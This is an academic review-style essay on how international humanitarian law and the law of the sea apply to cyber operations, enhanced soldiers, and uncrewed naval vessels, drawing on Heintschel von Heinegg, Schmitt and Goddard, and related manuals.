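*CPU and Keyboard* (Stadlmeier, 2018) surveys the law that would apply once someone had identified the attacker. The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against one another and allows self-defence against an armed attack, but its drafters in 1945 were thinking of armies. Stadlmeier's sources include work on the "Schmitt criteria", named after the American lawyer Michael Schmitt, for comparing a cyber operation with conventional force. They include how severe the consequences are, how quickly and directly they follow, and how deeply the operation intrudes into the other state. Opening a dam's gates by computer and drowning the village below would count as force, just as bombing the dam would, but taking a bank's website offline for an afternoon would not. Crashing a stock exchange is harder to classify, because it could cause enormous losses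 without any physical damage.

A state can hardly exercise its right of self-defence if it cannot tell who attacked it. Stadlmeier follows his pages on attribution with a section headed "What If Not…?"

IHL also applies during a war. Suppose an army wants to cut the electricity to an air-defence base, and the same grid supplies a hospital. The proportionality rule requires the army to estimate how many patients would die once the hospital's generators ran out of fuel, and to weigh those deaths against the military advantage of cutting the base's power. If the army used a worm that damaged every computer it could reach, the attack would be indiscriminate, because nobody could limit the effects to a military objective.

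The conference panel on cyber warfare saw two immense obstacles to complying with IHL: targets shared by civilians and the military, and programs that run out of control. It still agreed that existing law was sufficient for cyber attacks, except on attribution. It cited Stuxnet as proof that a cyber attack can precisely disable a single target.

Stuxnet is a good counterexample to the view that cyber weapons are indiscriminate by nature, but it does not show that they are usually precise. The worm spread to many thousands of computers outside the plant and did no physical damage there only because its makers had limited what triggered it. An attacker in a hurry might not do that. The exception for attribution is also very large. In Joerden's terms, the panel was satisfied with the evaluation rules for cyber attacks but doubted whether anyone could apply the imputation rules.

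An Article 36 review could in principle stop a reckless program before anyone used it, and Boothby spends about five pages of his chapter on cyber weapons. But reviewers first have to decide whether a piece of code is a weapon, which usually means deciding whether it can injure people or damage objects. Jevglevskaja (2021), in *Challenges to Article 36 Reviews Posed by (Autonomous) Cyber Capabilities*, notes that a cyber tool may do more harm than a conventional weapon and still escape review, because its effects are not an "attack" in the conventional sense. A program that erased a country's pension records might escape review in this way if data are not objects. She also asks when a cyber capability counts as new, which is hard to decide for software that programmers can rewrite overnight.

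### Soldiers with altered bodies and minds

The chapter by Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner deals with soldiers who remain on the battlefield. It reprints their 2016 article on technology that gives soldiers more than normal human abilities and is either inside the body or closely connected to it. Their examples include modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake and focused, and interfaces that let people fly drones by thought. Sharma and Jha (2025) trace efforts to enhance soldiers back to the ancient Greeks, who gave them opium in alcohol, and find that militaries around the world are still making such efforts. Speakers at the conference suggested a device in the soldier's body that would automatically prevent war crimes.

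Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner think an enhancement may be a weapon that needs a legal review, but they do not think the enhanced soldier is one. Modafinil is not a weapon because it does not injure the enemy. An artificial arm that fires ammunition is one, and a brain interface for flying armed drones is part of a weapon system. The classification also affects what an enemy may do. The law permits anti-tank weapons to cause worse injuries than weapons aimed at people, because destroying a tank brings a greater military advantage. If a chip in a soldier's brain counts as equipment, an enemy could similarly argue that it may overload the chip even if this causes brain damage. The treaty against blinding lasers covers only unenhanced eyesight, so a soldier with an optical implant may lose its protection.

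Soldiers also have rights against their own state. In 2003 Australia sent home about forty service members who had refused an anthrax vaccine on their way to the Middle East. Under a US Air Force consent form, taking the amphetamine Dexedrine was voluntary, but a pilot who refused it could be grounded. Soldiers have a stronger right to refuse experimental treatments, though it is doubtful how freely anyone consents when a superior is asking. Freedom of thought is absolute, so a drug that made soldiers find certain acts morally repugnant might violate it, even if the acts were war crimes. Enhancement could also weaken other protections. Courts treat depriving prisoners of sleep as inhuman because of the suffering it causes, and a captor might argue that someone engineered to need little sleep suffers less.

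Whether an enhanced soldier is to blame for a crime depends on how much of the decision was still his. In 2002 an American F-16 pilot in Afghanistan bombed Canadian troops on a firing exercise, killing four and wounding eight. He and the other pilot involved had taken dextroamphetamine and said that their superiors had told them to use it. The defence failed. It would also be hard to establish at the International Criminal Court, where intoxication excuses a defendant only if it destroyed his capacity to understand that he was acting unlawfully or to control what he did. Lesser impairment can only reduce the sentence. A defendant who took the drug voluntarily, knowing the risk, loses the excuse, but Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner question whether a soldier under orders ever takes a pill voluntarily.

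Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner describe an experiment at the University of Washington in which a researcher moved a colleague's hand from across the campus by sending brain signals over the internet. If someone did this to a soldier's trigger finger and the soldier could not resist, the shot would be the controller's act, and investigators would have to trace the controller through a network, as they do after a cyber attack.

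A drug that left soldiers unable to see that a massacre was wrong would be worse. The soldiers might have an excuse, and the people who supplied the drug could say that they had shot nobody. The state might also benefit, because genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and nobody could prove that intent in soldiers who had lost the ability to form it. Prosecutors could still look for the intent in the commanders who ordered the treatment. If they didn't, the drug would allow the kind of evasion of responsibility that worries Joerden.

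Soldier enhancement is probably not "dehumanization" as Heintschel von Heinegg and colleagues define it, since a pilot on amphetamines still flies the aircraft and decides when to fire. The conference's looser test of reduced human control would cover a soldier whose implant someone else can control, or whose moral choices a drug has determined in advance, but not most of the pills and exoskeletons that armies have tried.

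The older meaning of "dehumanization", treating people as less than human, may fit enhanced soldiers better. The legal scholar Shereshevsky expects people to argue that the laws of war should not apply equally to these soldiers, and compares this to an argument once made about "savage" enemies. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner insist that enhanced soldiers remain "at their core, fundamentally human", and that their human rights do not depend on having an unaltered body.

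## Heintschel von Heinegg on unmanned vessels

The law still treats a soldier as a soldier however much technology changes him, but a warship's status is less secure because the law of the sea defines a warship partly by its crew. A navy that sends out a vessel without a crew may therefore lose powers that only warships have. Heintschel von Heinegg examines this problem in his chapter. He had already made the argument in 2016, in a paper with the same title and almost the same notes, which appears in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Weapons and international rule of law* (2022). The chapter is behind a paywall and may differ from the paper in places.

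### What the vessels are and do

Heintschel von Heinegg defines unmanned maritime systems as self-propelled or remotely navigated craft that are "normally recoverable" and perform certain functions on the surface, half-submerged or underwater. A person may steer them from a distance or only supervise them, or they may do some or all of their work alone. He excludes mines and torpedoes, partly because a Hague convention of 1907 already regulates them and partly because torpedoes are not meant to be recovered.

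Much of the work unmanned craft do is civilian. Companies use them to inspect undersea cables and service offshore oil fields, and scientists use them for marine archaeology. In a 2004 plan, the US Navy ranked nine military tasks for underwater vehicles, with intelligence gathering first and urgent strikes last. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, describe craft that draw energy from waves and sunlight and can stay at sea for a year or more. They also describe the Sea Hunter, a 40-metre American trimaran built to find and follow submarines. It can operate for three months at a time under human supervision, and it may carry torpedoes, though a person would have to order their launch.

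The chapter's definition is now awkward because the words "normally recoverable" may exclude some of the best-known uncrewed craft of the 2020s. Ukraine's explosive sea drones travel like small boats but blow up with their target, as a torpedo does, so under this definition they are probably closer to torpedoes.

### Ship, warship or neither

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the 1982 treaty that governs most uses of the oceans, gives ships important rights but doesn't define "ship". Other treaties do. One on oil pollution covers any seagoing vessel, even one under tow, while the collision regulations cover craft that can serve as transport on water. A small underwater drone might therefore be a ship under the oil pollution treaty but not under the collision regulations. UNCLOS also requires every ship to have a qualified master, officers and crew, which suggests that its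 drafters had crewed vessels in mind.

Heintschel von Heinegg expects that many states would refuse to treat uncrewed craft as ships. He recommends that governments issue a joint statement recognising them as vessels, so that they would not have to amend a treaty.

Warship status is harder to obtain. Under Article 29 of UNCLOS, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces, bear the external marks of its nationality, and have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under regular military discipline. Heintschel von Heinegg thinks uncrewed craft could qualify if armed forces operate them exclusively for non-commercial government purposes. Schmitt and Goddard disagree. One can stretch the idea of command to include an officer at a console ashore, but on a plain reading a vessel with nobody on board has no crew. Their reading fits the text better, though they accept that the criteria may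 become less strict in time.

Putting one person back on board may not solve the problem. A writer for Lawfare considers a US Navy vessel that carries a civilian master mariner. If the mariner can override the vessel's preset orders, it is unclear how far the commanding officer ashore is responsible for what the vessel does.

### The drone from the Bowditch

The uncertainty does less harm in peacetime. On 15 December 2016, Chinese forces seized an underwater drone that an American government vessel, USNS Bowditch, was operating 50 nautical miles off the Philippine coast. The Pentagon said the drone collected data such as salinity and water temperature, and claimed it as a "sovereign immune vessel of the United States". China returned it five days later.

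Sovereign immunity means that other states may not board, seize or otherwise interfere with a craft. According to Heintschel von Heinegg, an uncrewed craft has this protection if it is state property or serves only non-commercial government purposes, whether or not it is a ship and whatever launched it. Schmitt and Goddard think the similar American position is sound. They report that the German navy's manual takes a narrower view, under which the craft is immune to the extent that a ship with immunity controls it. On either view, the United States had a good claim to the drone without having to prove it was a vessel. This helps explain why Heintschel von Heinegg thinks the unsettled status of uncrewed craft poses no "insurmountable problems" in peacetime.

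Heintschel von Heinegg is too confident that uncrewed craft have the right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross a country's territorial sea if they do it no harm. He considers this "safe to conclude" because the US handbook recognises the right and other states use such craft, but those states have made no statement on the point, and their silence is weak evidence. At the end of the paper he himself lists navigational rights among the unresolved issues, and Schmitt and Goddard think it too early to decide. A coastal state might have good reason to object, because innocent passage requires underwater vehicles to surface and forbids them to collect information to the state's detriment, and it would be hard to check what a passing drone was recording.

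### An uncrewed vessel stops a freighter

Suppose a navy at war sends an armed, uncrewed patrol vessel onto the high seas, with an officer controlling it from ashore. The vessel meets a neutral freighter bound for an enemy port. The officer suspects the freighter is carrying contraband, meaning goods that would help the enemy's war effort, and orders it to stop for a search.

Traditionally, only warships have the belligerent rights to stop, search and capture merchant ships. In 1856 states abolished privateering, the licensing of private ships to capture enemy trade, and the restriction to warships keeps such powers with navies. If the patrol vessel is not a warship, the freighter's captain can argue that he need not obey. But a merchant ship that resists a lawful search may become a target, so the meaning of "crew" in Article 29 could decide whether the navy may fire on civilian sailors.

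Heintschel von Heinegg identifies this obstacle for wartime and proposes two safeguards. The vessel should be identifiable as belonging to a belligerent's armed forces, since neutral ships will encounter it too, and the people who control or pre-program it should be under military discipline. His proposal keeps most of the purpose of Article 29 but drops the requirement that anyone be on board.

The Oslo Manual, a set of rules that Yoram Dinstein and Arne Willy Dahl published with a group of experts in 2020, takes the same position. Under its rules, a navy may use uncrewed craft to attack and to exercise other belligerent rights if the armed forces operate them, they bear military markings, and the people who control or deploy them are under military discipline. The manual isn't a treaty, and it isn't independent support for Heintschel von Heinegg either. Its commentary shares whole sentences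 with his paper, which refers at one point to "the present manual", so he probably drafted the text for some such project. He wanted the people who pre-program a vessel to be under military discipline, whereas under the Oslo commentary civilian programming doesn't affect the vessel's status. This difference matters for autonomous vessels because, when software selects which ships to stop, a civilian programmer may have more influence over the search than the officer who launched the vessel.

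Schmitt and Goddard's way round the problem is for a crewed warship to order the freighter to stop, then send an uncrewed craft to inspect its hull, just as it might send a boat. It is then the warship that exercises the right, provided it really controls the craft. This is legally safer, but the navy loses the advantage of a vessel that can patrol alone for months.

### The same vessel attacks a frigate

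Suppose the patrol vessel finds an enemy frigate in the open ocean and fires a torpedo at it. Heintschel von Heinegg argues that using the vessel in an attack makes it a means of warfare, whatever its status as a ship. It is not unlawful in itself, even if autonomous, but its use must comply with targeting law.

Weapons law applies to the vessel and its torpedo in general. A navy may not use them if they are of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, if it expects them to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, or if it cannot direct them at a specific military objective. A torpedo that homes in on a frigate's magnetic or other signature can pass this test. Heintschel von Heinegg adds that no existing naval weapon would do such environmental damage. That may soon change. Schmitt and Goddard mention reports that Russia was developing an underwater drone to carry a nuclear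 warhead up to 6,200 nautical miles.

Targeting law governs the particular attack. The frigate is a military objective, and with no civilians on board or nearby, there is no expected civilian harm to weigh. The officer must still take precautions in attack. Heintschel von Heinegg argues that customary law requires feasible precautions when one ship attacks another. He argues that the duty in Additional Protocol I to take "all reasonable precautions" at sea, which might seem to demand less than the duty on land to do everything feasible, applies only to naval operations that may affect civilians on land.

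He is less persuasive about the duty to choose a weapon that spares civilians. He expects it to have little effect because an uncrewed craft will probably carry only one type of weapon. But the duty applies to the attacker, who can choose which craft to send. Schmitt and Goddard give the example of a merchant ship trying to break a blockade. If an underwater vehicle could stop the ship by damaging its propeller, a commander would have to use the vehicle, where feasible, rather than a warship whose weapons would probably do more harm.

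The status problem applies to some extent in the frigate case too. Schmitt and Goddard call the use of force against the enemy the most significant of the rights reserved to warships. They would still allow the attack, because a navy may use uncrewed craft as equipment wherever it could use a torpedo, missile or mine. This comparison works well for a small craft that a warship launches an hour before the attack, but less well for a 40-metre vessel that has spent three months at sea.

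Heintschel von Heinegg had already compared new weapons with old naval ones in 2011, in remarks published in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *34th Round Table* (2022). He complained that the media portrayed drones as autonomous killing machines, and replied that weapons with pre-set parameters were nothing new. His example was naval mines, whose use he called "quite common and legally uncontested". Thurnher quotes those words in a note to his chapter.

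Heintschel von Heinegg was referring only to mines that respond to a ship's acoustic, electromagnetic or pressure signature, not to older mines that explode on contact with any hull. Such a mine also stays where people laid it, while an autonomous vessel may search for targets. In the same speech he warned that merely declaring that IHL applies and that states must review their weapons would not settle the legal issues, because distinction is already "a most demanding task" with conventional weapons.

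### Neutral waters

The rules of neutrality apply to every military uncrewed craft, armed or not. The patrol vessel may not attack the frigate in a neutral state's territorial sea or hide there afterwards. The neutral state may close its territorial sea to the vessel as long as it treats both sides alike, but the neutral state may not block passage through an international strait. In a neutral state's exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast, the navy may fight but must have due regard for the state's rights, such as its right to drill for oil.

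Schmitt and Goddard add that a neutral state must use force if necessary to stop a drone that carries out attacks from its waters. If the state fails to do so, the opposing belligerent may intervene. A small country with few patrol boats could find it very hard to stop submerged craft that it cannot detect.

### How isolated are targets at sea?

The conference panel on unmanned systems saw hardly any practical difficulty with distinction and proportionality at sea. Singer and Neugebauer cite the natural conditions and the isolation of military targets as reasons, without naming a speaker. The claim is plausible for a frigate in mid-ocean, and perhaps more so for a submarine. Schmitt and Goddard likewise expect proportionality to cause the fewest problems in naval warfare. They suggest programming a craft to attack only submarines with the signature of a particular enemy class, or to hold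 fire if any other ship is within the weapon's destructive radius.

If the frigate enters a busy strait with a ferry close behind it, it is no longer isolated. Schmitt and Goddard warn that it would be indiscriminate to send a craft that cannot tell warships from civilian vessels into a port that both use. It would be equally unlawful to have it attack every ship in a shared sea lane, even if some were warships. The craft could still have passed its legal review for use in open water.

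Merchant ships pose a problem even in open water. An enemy merchant ship becomes a lawful target if it carries troops, gathers intelligence or sails in a convoy under naval escort. Small coastal fishing boats are normally protected. Sensors may identify a trawler by its engine noise, but that noise doesn't show whether the crew are reporting a fleet's position by radio. The panel's argument is therefore sound for warships, but much weaker for ships that are lawful targets only because of what their crews are doing.

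### Sailors in the water

Suppose the torpedo sinks the frigate and a hundred sailors survive. Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention requires the parties, after each engagement, to take "all possible measures" to search for and collect the shipwrecked. A crewed warship could lower its boats once the fighting was over, but the unmanned patrol vessel may have no boats, no ladder and no crew to help survivors out of the water.

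Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017) point out in *Naval robots and rescue* that if only uncrewed craft can arrive in time, "all possible measures" to rescue sailors may mean no measures at all. The navy would then have obeyed the law even though the sailors drowned. This is harder to reconcile with the conference's finding that existing law is enough than a weapon that breaks the rules would be. Singer and Neugebauer could blame the makers or users of such a weapon, but here the rule itself requires less of a navy whose vessels can do less.

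The duty to rescue survivors has always had limits. A captain need not stop for them while nearby enemy forces can still attack, or if stopping would put his own crew at disproportionate risk. Sparrow and colleagues defend the remaining duty because anyone who goes to sea may need rescuing, and the burden on each ship is usually small. They also argue that rescue spares families the misery of not knowing what happened, and that by rescuing an enemy, sailors recognise him as a fellow human being in need. They worry that engineers, who are unlikely ever to need rescue at sea, will not think to provide for it.

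One reasonable reply is that nobody expects a mine, torpedo or cruise missile to pick up survivors. Another is that the duty falls on the warring party as a whole, which may send another ship. Stopping to help could also reveal the position of a submarine drone whose value depends on staying hidden. Sparrow and colleagues answer that the comparison with torpedoes weakens as uncrewed craft take on more complex operations, and they want designers to enable these craft to give at least some help. Even releasing a life raft or transmitting the survivors' position would be useful.

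Heintschel von Heinegg does not discuss rescue in his paper, which is a conspicuous omission because he would give uncrewed craft the navigation rights of ships. A navy that claims passage for its patrol vessel on the grounds that it is like a ship would have trouble arguing that the vessel is too much like a torpedo to have a duty of rescue. The problem is also unresolved in US naval circles. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* lists the duty to assist people at sea among the rules that are hard to apply without a crew.

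### Manuals and navies since 2018

Heintschel von Heinegg relied on the 2007 edition of the American naval handbook, which the U.S. Navy's *The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2017) had replaced by the time the book appeared. Another edition followed in March 2022. According to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, the 2022 edition allows only warships to exercise belligerent rights at sea in an international armed conflict. Yet Kraska reads the same edition as allowing uncrewed vessels to attack military objectives in his Korean-language article *2022년 해군 작전법에 관한 지휘관 지침서와 무인자율주행함* (2022). Both statements can be true only if uncrewed vessels can be warships or if they attack merely as weapons.

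*The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, published by the Beijing think tank SCSPI, calls the American handbook's treatment of sea drones the "most egregious example" of a US attempt to make international law unilaterally. A handbook cannot bind other states, but customary law develops partly through states asserting rights that others accept or reject.

Heintschel von Heinegg later co-wrote the Newport Manual, which experts from six countries published in 2023. In Defense One (2023), the experts describe it as the first attempt since 1955 to restate only the existing law of naval warfare, and say they also sought to describe states' approaches to unmanned systems. According to Just Security's *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare Facilitates Interoperability*, the manual draws on the practice of major maritime powers, which are also the states with the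 most to gain from uncrewed fleets.

Other experts have been less convinced. The San Remo Manual, a 1990s restatement that Heintschel von Heinegg cites throughout his chapter, is being revised. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* reports "considerable opposition" in the drafting group to counting certain unmanned systems as warships, although many navies increasingly use them. CIMSEC's *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* also treats the question as unsettled and recommends international agreements, much as Heintschel von Heinegg had recommended a joint statement.

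Navies are developing uncrewed vessels before the legal question is settled. *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, counts 60 development programmes for uncrewed maritime systems. Ukraine's use of sea drones has added state practice on attacks, where the law was already fairly clear. It does little to establish whether an uncrewed vessel may stop a neutral freighter, because a drone built to explode cannot inspect cargo.
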